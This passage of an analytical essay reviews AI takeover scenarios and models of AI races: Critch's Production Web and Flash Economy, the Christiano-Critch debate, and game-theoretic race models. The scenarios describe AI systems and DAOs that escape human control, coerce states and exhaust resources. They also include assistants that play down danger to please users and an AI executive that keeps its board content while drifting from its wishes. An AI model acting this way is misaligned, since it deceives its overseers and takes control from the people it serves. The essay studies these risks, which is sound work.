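This is a serious problem for part 1 of *What failure looks like*, which requires AI to be misaligned enough to take society off course but not enough to make people rebel. Kulveit and colleagues can avoid the problem by assuming that alignment succeeds. But then AI would give its users honest warnings and owners would keep their property, which makes it harder to explain how everyone loses power.

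Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment treat society as passive, though workers have resisted new technology before. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 to demand rules on AI. The workers AI now threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. Jedlička expects political blocs to form for and against AI, and the United States, China and the European Union to follow different paths, making a single worldwide drift into powerlessness unlikely.

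His examples show that people resist new machines, but not that resistance succeeds. He grants that the direct effects of the early machine-breaking were often short-lived. A strike also works only if the employer needs the strikers. Hollywood writers could hurt the studios in 2023 because the studios could not yet replace them, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would lose this leverage. Resistance would have to come early, while wages might still be rising.

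Differences between countries might not help humans keep control either. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries accept slower growth to protect human influence, the strongest economies may be those whose people have the least power. It is therefore crucial how much growth a country would give up by keeping people in charge, which nobody knows.

People may also struggle to agree that anything is going wrong. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* observes that many proposed measures can't distinguish AI that empowers people from AI that disempowers them. For example, if everyone uses AI to write all their code, they may have lost control of their work or may simply be getting more done. The post suggests adding interviews and other social research to usage figures.

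When Davidson tried to construct the best case for gradual disempowerment, he found it more convincing than he had expected. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, with hundreds of smaller firms adapting their systems for sale. In his scenario, using slightly misaligned AI gives people an advantage over others, so they adopt beliefs that excuse it. They come to think that AI systems are entitled to pursue their own aims, or that what happens in 20 years is not their concern. Most choose assistants that play down the danger, and they feel insulted when other assistants warn them about it. Some people still want truthful AI and can buy it, but they object to much of what is happening and start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. The number of sellers matters more in this scenario than the speed of progress, because if one company controlled all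 advanced AI and insisted that it be truthful, nobody could switch to a supplier with more comforting answers.

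## The view that competition can destroy human control at any speed

Critch thinks competition could cause a catastrophe quickly or slowly. If the competitors are AI systems, they speed up along with everything else, so a fast takeoff doesn't protect people from competition. He made this argument on 31 March 2021 by telling similar stories that unfold at two different speeds and asking readers to notice what they had in common.

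### What keeps a group walking

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* uses a group of people walking to a restaurant as an everyday example of a robust agent-agnostic process. If something distracts one of them, the others keep going and she hurries to catch up. Whoever is in front tends to choose the route, but that person changes along the way. The walk is an example of such a process because it continues no matter who wanders off or who leads.

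It may be easier to keep one person away from the restaurant by persuading her whole group to eat elsewhere than by persuading her to leave the group. Critch thinks the same could be true of AI. A regulator that shut down one reckless company might achieve little if a competitor took over its customers the next week.

The example does not depend on how fast the group walks. Critch argues that the rules and incentives agents face make such a process more or less likely. He therefore treats prevention as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people produce a desired result. Some of these processes could be useful. For example, he endorses a proposal for companies to compete to supply AI regulation, which might help regulation keep pace with the technology.

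An important difference between this example and his AI stories is that the walkers all want dinner, and this shared goal brings the straggler back. In the AI stories nobody wants the outcome, so competitive pressure has to keep actors from dropping out.

### The Production Web in three orders

The slow story begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language skills with planning. Rival software firms use it to build assistants for managers, who find that the software can manage their staff without them. Companies that keep human managers fall behind. Automated firms in construction, materials, real estate and utilities start to trade mostly with one another and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Within a few years, machines have replaced all the workers at most of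 these firms, and the workers have left with generous retirement packages.

At this stage people have little to complain about, because goods are very cheap. That also makes the companies hard to sue, since antitrust enforcement depends mainly on whether consumers are worse off. The companies stop using human-run banks, which are too slow for them, and auditors lose the paper trail. Even board members cannot tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the factories are too well defended to attack and people depend on them too much to close them. The companies then use up or ruin the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need to survive.

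Critch then changes the order of events. In a second version, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In a third, banks automate themselves to keep up with their customers, and governments respond by demanding detailed reports on what the companies spend and why. Some countries relax these rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to relax theirs or lose influence. Citizens ask for a shutdown, but their governments see no way to impose one without a civil war.

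All three versions end the same way because each involves the same pressure to produce more, faster. Critch compares this pressure to a control loop. A thermostat brings a room back to the set temperature whichever window someone opens. Similarly, competition in these stories keeps replacing slow producers, such as people, with fast ones, whichever job is lost first. He concludes that one could foresee people losing their place in the economy without foreseeing the order in which it happens.

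He sees two ways to intervene. Developers could give every AI system a strong aversion to pushing people aside, or governments and companies could reduce the competitive pressure to a level people can tolerate. He thinks both are valuable and arguably necessary.

One author's three versions of a story don't show that a real economy would behave like this. One reviewer has had everyone they mentor on alignment study the post, but still found it unconvincing to assume that a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against a firm that replaces its staff. The reviewer thought more work on the scenarios could probably resolve most of these doubts. The doubts matter more for the slow story than for a fast one, because a company that would lose its market in ten years has time to lobby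 for protection.

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), which classifies large-scale AI risks by who is accountable for them, revised the story. In its version, the companies' AI systems learn their goals by imitating human business leaders, so they pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status. The ending is also less certain. At best, people manage to shut the web down and then live through decades of economic disruption, possibly including famine.

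The revision also explains more clearly why automated companies come to trade among themselves. Automating a company speeds up its work, but a deal still has to wait for the slower party. Fast companies therefore prefer to deal with other fast companies, and a firm that keeps people in charge loses business partners as well as customers. Once the fast companies can supply each other with everything they need, they no longer have a commercial reason to look after people as workers or buyers.

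### A war and an economy at machine speed

The "flash crash" of 2010 was something like a fast structural failure. Trading algorithms from many companies reacted to one another and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes. Critch and Russell use it as an example of harm for which nobody was primarily responsible. People later stepped in and reversed the damage, so the crash shows that this kind of failure can happen quickly but is little evidence of whether it could be permanent.

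In Critch's "Flash War", two countries each build AI that monitors the other's weapons, hoping to deter an attack. Each sets its system to retaliate automatically with full force. One system malfunctions and the resulting war kills everyone. Critch then changes the scenario so that people make the decision, under public orders to retaliate if the system reports an attack. The system wrongly reports one, they follow their orders, and the war again kills everyone.

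Critch accepts that this is also an accident, and that a more reliable detector would make it less likely. But the fault is fatal only because each country has promised to annihilate the other if attacked. He attributes that to distrust between them and the lack of any way to calm a crisis.

One commenter on the post doubted that leaders would irreversibly hand such decisions to a system so bad at predicting disaster, because an AI good enough to be given them should be able to warn leaders of the danger. Another replied that leaders might see AI outperform people at many other tasks and wrongly assume it was good at this one too, especially if a rival's progress left them little time to test it. The reply seems plausible for a new weapon that nobody has used in a real crisis.

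We can't learn much about takeoff from the flash war, however. A warning system can malfunction long before AI reaches human level, so two countries could have a flash war during a takeoff lasting decades, or before any takeoff. Critch's claim about speed therefore rests mainly on his "Flash Economy", in which the AI systems themselves improve within months.

The economic story begins with CoinMart, a fictional company that wants people to use its new digital currency. On day 1 it releases free software that can bargain in ordinary language. Developers use it to build decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which are businesses run by software that arrange deals between companies and take a share of the profit. Events then move quickly:

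- By day 30, developers have deployed five DAOs, and by day 60 there are dozens.
- By day 90, many DAOs can predict how companies and the stock market will behave. Many also start AI research programmes of their own.
- Between days 90 and 100, some DAOs begin leaking true information about companies through anonymous news sites, to make those companies more willing to deal with them. Others copy the tactic between days 120 and 180.
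- By day 150, DAOs have deals with almost every major company.
- In the second half of the year, one rich DAO buys up real estate companies and builds free homes. By the end of month 12 it is building 100,000 a day.
- Early in year two, a DAO gets every nuclear-armed state to give up its nuclear weapons, with armed drones visiting some of the leaders. Three DAOs then start covering the planet with factories that build more factories, and divide the Earth among themselves to avoid a fight.

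People are delighted for most of this time. Some officials worry, but governments respond more slowly than they would to a pandemic because the DAOs seem to do so much good. The story ends as the Production Web does, with people unable to stop the factories and running out of what they need to live.

Competition plays much the same role as in the slow story. The DAOs look for better bargaining methods because these earn them more, and when one finds a tactic that works, others copy it within weeks. Software can go through several rounds of competition in the time a human company might take to approve a budget.

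### Whether the AI in these stories is misaligned

Christiano objected in the comments that the systems in the Production Web must be misaligned in the ordinary sense. He asked why any company would aim for maximum production if its AI was aligned with its shareholders. An aligned company might also automate everything, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as possible, but its shareholders would still own the proceeds. If food or oxygen ran short, the company's AI would work to secure it for them. He also asked why an aligned AI chief executive wouldn't explain to the board where things were heading.

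Critch answered that by then the board would have told it not to. At first the AI meets the board regularly. The meetings keep it close to what the board wants but slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to agree on a way to stop together.

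He also objected to treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks, because the effect of small faults grows with repetition. For example, 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. This is a fair warning, but it assumes that the faults compound and that nobody corrects them along the way.

Christiano was not persuaded. He considered it a central example of misalignment when an AI keeps the board content from day to day while drifting further from what the board really wants. Much of the disagreement is about the meaning of "misalignment". Both describe a company whose AI no longer does what its owners want, and Critch would attribute this to the deal that the boards failed to make.

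They disagreed more substantially about how much a company gains by neglecting people. Christiano thought the gain would be tiny. He estimated that if the average investor saves 99 percent of her income and one who cares about human welfare saves only 95 percent, the second investor's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income saved, her share would fall by only about a third. On either figure, competition would take a very long time to push out people who spend a little on staying alive.

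Critch accepted that supporting people would be a small burden in the long run, but expected neglecting them to bring an advantage early in a takeoff. He imagined two rival cultures that both want to preserve human values. A group within one of them cares mainly about efficiency and gives its side a small advantage, too small to alarm anybody. The other side copies it to keep up. The efficiency-minded groups on both sides then cooperate easily because they want the same simple thing, and they eventually overwhelm the cultures they came from.

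Christiano asked for a concrete example of this cooperation. If American manufacturers gave their know-how to Chinese ones, they would lose money and competition would eliminate them. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. But Christiano had the stronger case on this point. Companies that served their shareholders faithfully could make that deal too, so it doesn't explain why the companies that neglect people would win.

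A week after Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which he had written some months earlier. The plots are similar, but Christiano's title describes an alignment failure. One researcher who summarised both stories thought each was plausible only if alignment and coordination both failed, so largely fixing either would make it implausible. Critch agreed. The Production Web is therefore weak support for the view that competition would be the main cause of a catastrophe, since by Critch's own account good enough alignment would also prevent the one in his story.

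Critch later described a danger that better alignment would not remove. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he gave a 35 percent chance that people would go extinct after losing control of one of the first AGI systems. He put a further 50 percent on extinction through the gradual automation of an economy that no longer needs people. He expects some people to accept or even welcome this outcome, and AI systems that obeyed them would help bring it about.

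This avoids Christiano's objection, because a company's AI could be perfectly aligned with an owner who doesn't care whether humanity survives. The evidence for such owners is thin. Critch estimates, from conversations with hundreds of colleagues, that 1 to 10 percent of AI developers feel this way. Competition would also explain only part of the harm, since much of it would come from what these people want. Competition would matter mainly if their companies outgrew the ones that looked after people, which brings back the dispute over how large that growth advantage would be.

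### How much independence the fast stories show

The Flash Economy makes a good case that competition between AI systems could do its damage within a year or two, but the danger may still depend on speed. Critch thinks a flash war might be more likely to cause extinction than a slow one, because a slow war gives people more chances to make peace. Another participant in the discussion similarly thought that a slower takeoff would make a catastrophe involving many systems less likely, but would reduce the danger from a single system much more.

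In the slow story, the harm is too gradual to rally people against, while in the fast one they have no time to organise. Measures against one of these failures might therefore do little about the other. For example, a yearly review of how much of the economy people still controlled could help in the slow story, but in the fast one the DAOs would have reached nearly every major company before the first review was due.

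Critch's 2024 forecast is also more sensitive to speed than his 2021 argument. He called the process behind his 50 percent figure "multipolar" and "gradual", and expected it to become irreversible mostly between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying in the decade after that. When a reader asked whether technology advanced enough to kill everyone within a decade would make such a long process redundant, Critch replied that if everyone were dead by 2035, loss of control over an early AGI would be the more likely cause. Expecting a slow process is still consistent with believing that competition could destroy human control at any speed.

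Every story needs several actors. If there were only one country, the faulty system in the Flash War would have nobody to retaliate against. The Flash Economy has dozens of DAOs because CoinMart gives its software away on the first day. *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021), which compares the seven takeover stories discussed earlier, describes the Flash Economy's jump in ability as unprecedentedly fast but slow enough for several systems to have the new capabilities. The rivalry therefore depends on somebody sharing or leaking the breakthrough early.

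Suppose that CoinMart had kept its software secret. By day 90 it might have owned the only systems in the world that could reliably predict the stock market and do their own AI research. No rival DAOs would have existed to copy their tactics, and the outcome would have depended much more on what CoinMart wanted and whether its software followed instructions. That situation would also be dangerous, but competition would no longer be the cause.

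Critch finds it especially plausible that several agents would be trading or fighting with one another, whatever the speed of takeoff. He admits that a single dominant power could also cover the Earth with self-copying factories, but thinks rivals would be more likely to build them, because competition favours whoever produces fastest. This is a reason to fear a world with many powers, but not a reason to expect one after a fast takeoff.

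On this argument, the coordination-centred view does not depend on a slow takeoff, but it still depends on there being several actors, and speed may affect how many there are. In the scenario, dozens of DAOs appear within 60 days, and none gets far enough ahead in that time to shut the others out. If the first DAO had needed only a week to become unbeatable, the free software would have reached everyone else too late.

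## The view that a winner-take-all prize makes the race the danger

If developers expect one of them to win quickly and completely, they will see coming second as almost worthless, so each has a reason to give up safety for speed. Some researchers therefore think competition does the most harm in the years before anyone wins. On this view, expecting a fast takeoff with one winner strengthens the case for coordination rather than weakening it, because that expectation encourages developers to compete recklessly.

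Several researchers have built mathematical models of winner-take-all races, in which whoever finishes first gets all or nearly all of the prize. The models show what the danger depends on, and in some of them a modest change of assumptions removes it. They can't predict how real companies or states will behave.

### The basic model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described a race between n teams to build the first AI. It has these rules:

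- Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

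A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The upper limit on capability, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. Dropping every precaution adds at most one point to a team's score, which is a lot if capabilities range from 0 to 1 but little if they range from 0 to 20.

Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own level of safety while the others keep theirs. The result depends on what the teams know.

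Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A laboratory can be in this position if it knows exactly what staff and computers it has but not how hard the problem is. All teams then choose the same safety, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), so it gains se from each extra win. But the wins it would have had anyway become more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain and the cost are equal:

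se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

When μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 1/2, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, the safety level falls to 1/5 and the risk rises to 80 percent.

If each team knows its own capability but not the others', weak teams take more risks than strong ones. A team with capability x chooses a safety of x/(en − e + 1). The most capable team still wins, so the result is very dangerous only if even the best team is weak.

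### When everyone knows who is ahead

The calculation is simplest when all capabilities are public. Suppose the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ and chooses safety s. To win, the runner-up has to make up the whole of Δ by being less careful, so its own safety must be just under s − Δ. Winning is then worth about s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). It gains by overtaking if

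s − Δ > s(1 − e), which means s > Δ/e

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of Δ/e, up to the maximum of 1. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would reduce its own safety to overtake it.

With enmity at 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety of 0.2, so the risk of disaster is 80 percent. If it chose a safety of 0.5, the runner-up could win with a safety just under 0.3 and would prefer that risk of disaster to certain defeat. A leader that is 0.8 ahead can choose a safety of 0.8, which cuts the risk to 20 percent. A lead of 1 or more removes the risk, and disaster is certain if the two are tied.

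Averaging over all the capabilities that chance might hand out gives the overall risk in each case:

| What teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Overall risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en) if μ < en; otherwise 0 |
| Only their own, x | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nμ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] if μ < en − e + 1; otherwise (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)μⁿ] |
| Everyone's | Δ/e | 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] if μ < e; otherwise 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)μⁿ] |

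These formulas give the following risks for a few combinations of teams, skill and enmity:

| Teams | μ | e | Know nothing | Know their own capability | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

Reducing enmity between teams never makes the race more dangerous, and neither does making skill matter more. Adding teams usually increases the risk, but it can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. For example, with the importance of skill (μ) at 4 and enmity (e) at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7 percent to 4.0 percent, because it is unlikely that all five teams will be weak.

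More surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing about any team's capabilities. A team that knows a rival is close behind also knows that cutting safety slightly could decide the race. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning a harm that comes from knowing something true.

In this model, the race is most dangerous when it is close and the prize is decisive, and a large lead removes the danger of the race only if the teams know about it. For example, if two teams have enmity of 1 and capabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 when both capabilities are public. When it knows only its own capability, it chooses 0.25, because its rival might be right behind it.

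The teams need to be comparable only before the race ends, and the model does not specify takeoff speed. The expectation of a fast takeoff affects the model only through enmity, which is near 1 if teams believe that the first AI will give its owner a decisive strategic advantage.

The disaster is still a technical failure. The model assumes that full precautions always work, so it leaves out the possibility, raised earlier, that alignment is too hard even for a patient team.

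### When the better team can lose

In the basic model the highest score always wins, which makes small leads extremely valuable. Real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck by adding a number m, which they call decisiveness. If two states have scores of k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

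exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)]

A state with a score 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1 and 98 percent of the time if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the higher-scoring state's chance of winning approaches 100 percent and the leader's safety approaches Δ/e, as before.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous. When decisiveness (m) is very low, dropping a precaution hardly improves a state's chances of winning, so it has little reason to drop any. Both states then choose full safety, even if losing would be as bad as a disaster. A winner-take-all prize therefore makes the race dangerous only if the competitors also think that a little extra speed will probably win it.

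Luck also changes the effect of openness. With μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. Below that, public knowledge makes the race safer, because the danger it removes by showing some laggards that they have no hope of winning is greater than the danger it adds by alarming closely matched states.

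Emery-Xu and colleagues think states will see a race as decisive when they expect rapid progress. Their main historical example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work, and American spending on it rose enormously. The example fits the theory, but the war had also grown by then, which gave both governments another reason to hurry.

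A race can also start from a mistake about who is ahead. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union had a large lead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own as fast as it could. In 1961 the United States, which had 40 of these missiles, learned that the Soviet Union had 4.

In the model so far, only the winner can cause a disaster. If both sides run dangerous tests during the race, the loser's precautions matter too, and each side has less reason to be careful. If neither state knows its own or the other's capability, enmity is 1, and the loser's safety counts as much as the winner's, each state chooses half the safety it would otherwise have chosen (unless it had more than enough reason to be fully safe). This is because caution slows each state as much as before but prevents only half as much of the risk.

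### Near prizes and distant ones

A model with a single choice leaves out the money that developers earn during the race. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), teams work through W rounds. They earn a small benefit b in each round, and the first to finish wins a large prize B. Unsafe teams work v times as fast as safe ones, but with probability p they suffer a setback that wipes out their winnings.

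If the prize is near, so that B/W is much larger than b, the per-round benefits hardly matter. Two safe teams share the prize, which is worth B/(2W) to each of them per round. Two unsafe teams share it v times as quickly but keep it only with probability 1 − p. Everyone is therefore better off with safe development if

1 > (1 − p)v, which means p > 1 − 1/v

But a team that is unsafe while its rival is safe takes the whole prize instead of half. Against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, a team does better by being safe only if p is above 1 − 1/(3v). If unsafe teams are 50 percent faster, this limit is 78 percent and the earlier one is 33 percent. When p is between the two limits, all the teams would gain if everyone were safe, but teams that imitate whoever is doing best end up unsafe.

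Safe teams usually do better when the prize is distant. In one set of simulations, the prize was 10,000, the regular income was 4 a round, and the chance of a setback was 60 percent. When the race lasted 100 rounds, the prize averaged 100 a round, and unsafe development took over. When it lasted a million rounds, the prize averaged 0.01 a round, far less than the regular income, and safe teams predominated. Han and colleagues also found that when the prize is distant and setbacks are unlikely, teams can be too cautious for the general good.

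On this view, the danger depends on how much of the reward comes at the end of the race. The prize can be near because AI will soon reach human level, but that is separate from how long the takeoff lasts afterwards. A gradual takeoff would probably bring developers substantial income along the way. If that income were large compared with the advantage of finishing first, a gradual takeoff would weaken the incentive to cut back on safety.

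Adding teams widens the range of conditions in which individual incentives lead to a worse outcome for everyone, because it becomes more likely that at least one team will act unsafely and win. In this model most of the harm falls on the reckless team, but when the prize is near, the results stay the same if the teams share the harm.

### Laggards with something to lose

The basic model makes a large lead look safe because a team that is far behind can't win, however reckless it is. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) drops that assumption. In its model, two states learn about a technology over time, and each repeatedly chooses whether to deploy it now or wait until they understand it better. The state that is behind may still be able to win by deploying first.

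As a simplified example, suppose a developer values winning at 1, a rival's win at 0.5 and a disaster at 0. If it is behind and waits, it will certainly lose and get 0.5. If it deploys now, it has a 30 percent chance of winning, a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster and a 60 percent chance of losing to its rival. Deploying is worth 0.3 + (0.6 × 0.5) = 0.6, so it deploys. If its technology were so poor that it had only a 2 percent chance of winning, with the same risk of disaster, deploying would be worth 0.46 and it would wait. It would also wait if it had caught up and waiting gave it an even chance of winning with no risk of disaster, since that is worth 0.75.

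This matches the pattern Stafford and colleagues describe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard stays out unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it cuts corners, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. On this account, a lead makes the race safer only if it is so large that gambling isn't worthwhile for the laggard. A six-month lead might not be enough if the rival could release a half-tested system next week.

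A laboratory game points the same way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports, as its title states, that players turned to unsafe development when they fell behind. With players who are always safe or always unsafe, the expected payoffs are:

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | 59 | 5.4 |
| **Always unsafe** | 121.6, if no setback | 68, if no setback |

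Let p be the chance that a setback wipes out an unsafe winner's earnings. If p is below 51.5 percent, 121.6 × (1 − p) is more than 59, so a player facing a safe rival does better by being unsafe. If p is above 92.1 percent, a player does better by being safe even against an unsafe rival. Between those figures, each player does best by copying its rival, so both may be safe or both unsafe.

The game's rules may explain some of the effect of falling behind. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which has language models play the same kind of game, only a winner can suffer the setback. A company that loses keeps its earlier earnings however unsafe it was. Recklessness can therefore hurt a player who is behind only if that player goes on to win. Real companies or countries that fall behind could be just as reckless if their investors or citizens bore the losses, but losing the race would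 not protect them from a catastrophe that killed everyone. The language models chose more extreme strategies than people did, so human experiments may be a poor guide to competition between AI systems.

### Whether competitors can slow down together

A firm that can watch its rivals may hold back for as long as they do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied this in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which models a race with no finish line. Two firms earn profits that rise with their own capability and fall with their rival's. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, more slowly than the firms can. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

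Suppose both firms' profits grow by 10 percent a year when they race and by 5 percent when they keep pace with safety. Racing then leaves both worse off if it creates a danger equivalent to a steady risk of more than 5 percent a year. Even so, they may keep racing, because each would like to go faster than the other. If the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome among strategies that depend only on the firms' current positions. If the risk is high, they slow down out of self-interest. At intermediate levels of risk, both outcomes are stable, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Racing can remain stable even if safety research moves almost as fast as the firms.

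Restraint works in this model because each firm can see its rival speed up and respond. If new systems stay secret for a time, a firm that breaks the truce can build a bigger lead before anyone reacts, so a longer delay makes cheating more attractive. Secrecy is therefore harmful in this model, but it can help in the basic model, where teams choose their level of safety once and cannot respond to one another's choices.

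Takeoff speed probably matters more for this kind of restraint than for the race itself, because developers can cut safety in a single decision but need time to learn that their rivals are keeping to a bargain. Three months of secrecy might hide one modest improvement in a gradual takeoff, but the entire race in a fast one.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic about whether self-interest will restrain the players. If a catastrophe would hurt them all equally, whoever caused it, then the loss from one is the same whether a player deploys now or lets its rival go first. The prize still depends on who deploys first, so players may deploy early even though they expect a net loss once they count the risk. The paper calls the conditions under which this happens the "suicide region".

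The cancellation seems to hold only if waiting doesn't make catastrophe less likely. That assumption is reasonable if a rival is about to deploy something equally dangerous. But the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can lower the risk by pausing, so they still have a selfish reason for caution. Whether a real developer has the same reason depends largely on whether it believes its own restraint would make catastrophe less likely or only change who causes it.

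### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

Developers might rush even without a prize for coming first, because each bears only part of the risk it creates. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to separate this incentive from the incentive to win the prize. The model covers a takeoff that begins with AI able to automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three laboratories divide their computing power among customers, capability research and safety research.

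When the laboratories race, the takeoff lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. A common rule that set the amount of capability research in the laboratories' joint interest would lengthen the takeoff to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 4.1 percent, mainly because safety knowledge would have more time to build up. Even with the same technology, then, the speed of takeoff depends partly on how hard the developers compete, though most arguments about takeoff treat that speed as independent of the race.

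Removing the contest for the prize, while leaving the shared risk in place, closes more than 90 percent of the gap between those two chances of catastrophe. It closes less of the gap if each laboratory already counts the full risk. The average over the two possible orders of these changes is 65 percent, or 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75.

These percentages are weaker evidence than they look. Gan did not measure how strongly laboratories respond to the prize. Gan assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that result. Since the other motives in the model are weak, the contest had to account for most of the hurry. The 18 months and the 75 percent are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The method also fails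 for takeoffs shorter than about 13 months, because no strength of contest then leads laboratories to choose the assumed amount of research. It therefore provides little evidence about the fast takeoffs that matter to the dependence argument.

Gan's comparison of policies is still useful. If one laboratory adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls much less than if every laboratory had to adopt it. Requiring every laboratory to give a quarter of its computing power to safety would reduce the chance of catastrophe only from 75 percent to 53.6 percent, because the laboratories would keep racing. Gan makes the same criticism of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model each laboratory still gains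 as much as before from going faster.

### If the prize is shared, or safety costs no speed

In the basic model, sharing the prize amounts to lowering enmity, since the losers get something from the winner's success. If the leader is 0.2 ahead, the risk of disaster is 80 percent when enmity is 1 and 60 percent when it is 0.5. The risk is zero when enmity is 0.2 or lower, because the runner-up would rather lose safely than win dangerously.

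*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to two countries choosing between a race and a moratorium. A country that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and one that loses safely gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. The paper sets safety at 1 for a moratorium and 0.85 for a race. If 0.85 is the chance of avoiding disaster and a disaster is worth 0, a country that races and is certain to win has an expected payoff of 0.85. With W at 0.1, a country that stays out and loses safely gets 0.9, so it has no reason to race even if racing would guarantee a win.

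Competitors could share the prize in several ways. Under a windfall clause, a company promises to give away part of any enormous profits, and *Strategic Preemption* finds that a large enough share would eliminate the suicide region. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, consider a bargain in which the leader shares other discoveries if the laggard stays out of the dangerous race. When the rewards for being ahead are high, the bargain works only for certain sizes of gap between leader and laggard. Gan finds that laboratories would slow to the coordinated pace if each immediately published its capability research, because nobody could get ahead. In practice, laboratories publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

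The prize may also be smaller than people think. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that winner-take-all assumptions could be wrong if several developers finish close together, or if spying and independent discovery prevent any one developer from keeping the technology to itself. Racing would then be a mistake, but developers would be more careful only if they knew that. Spreading the technology also has a drawback for anyone persuaded by Critch, since it leaves many comparable powers competing, as in his Flash Economy.

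The other crucial assumption is that safety slows a team down. Suppose each unit of safety lowers a team's score by only k points instead of a whole point. The earlier calculation then gives a leader's safety of Δ/(ke). With a lead (Δ) of 0.2 and enmity (e) of 1, the risk is 80 percent if k is 1 but 20 percent if k is 0.25. If safety doesn't slow a team down, or makes it faster, no team has a reason to skimp on it, even when the teams are tied and the prize is control of the world.

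A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the model, *ai arms race*, suggested that developers may need some kinds of safety to make their AI effective in the real world. That seems right for faults that customers notice, such as an assistant ignoring instructions. The suggestion is much less plausible for a six-month delay spent looking for faults that may not exist and that no customer would see. The race is most dangerous where preventing a catastrophe depends on that kind of testing.

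Making safety easier to achieve might not help as much as the arithmetic suggests, because it can tempt competitors to deploy systems they would otherwise have held back. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. Suppose two states are using a system with a 5 percent chance of disaster and avoiding a more powerful one with a 30 percent chance. If researchers halve the danger of the powerful system to 15 percent, both states may decide it is now worth using, which would triple the risk they run.

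## Two-actor races in AI 2027 and other scenario exercises

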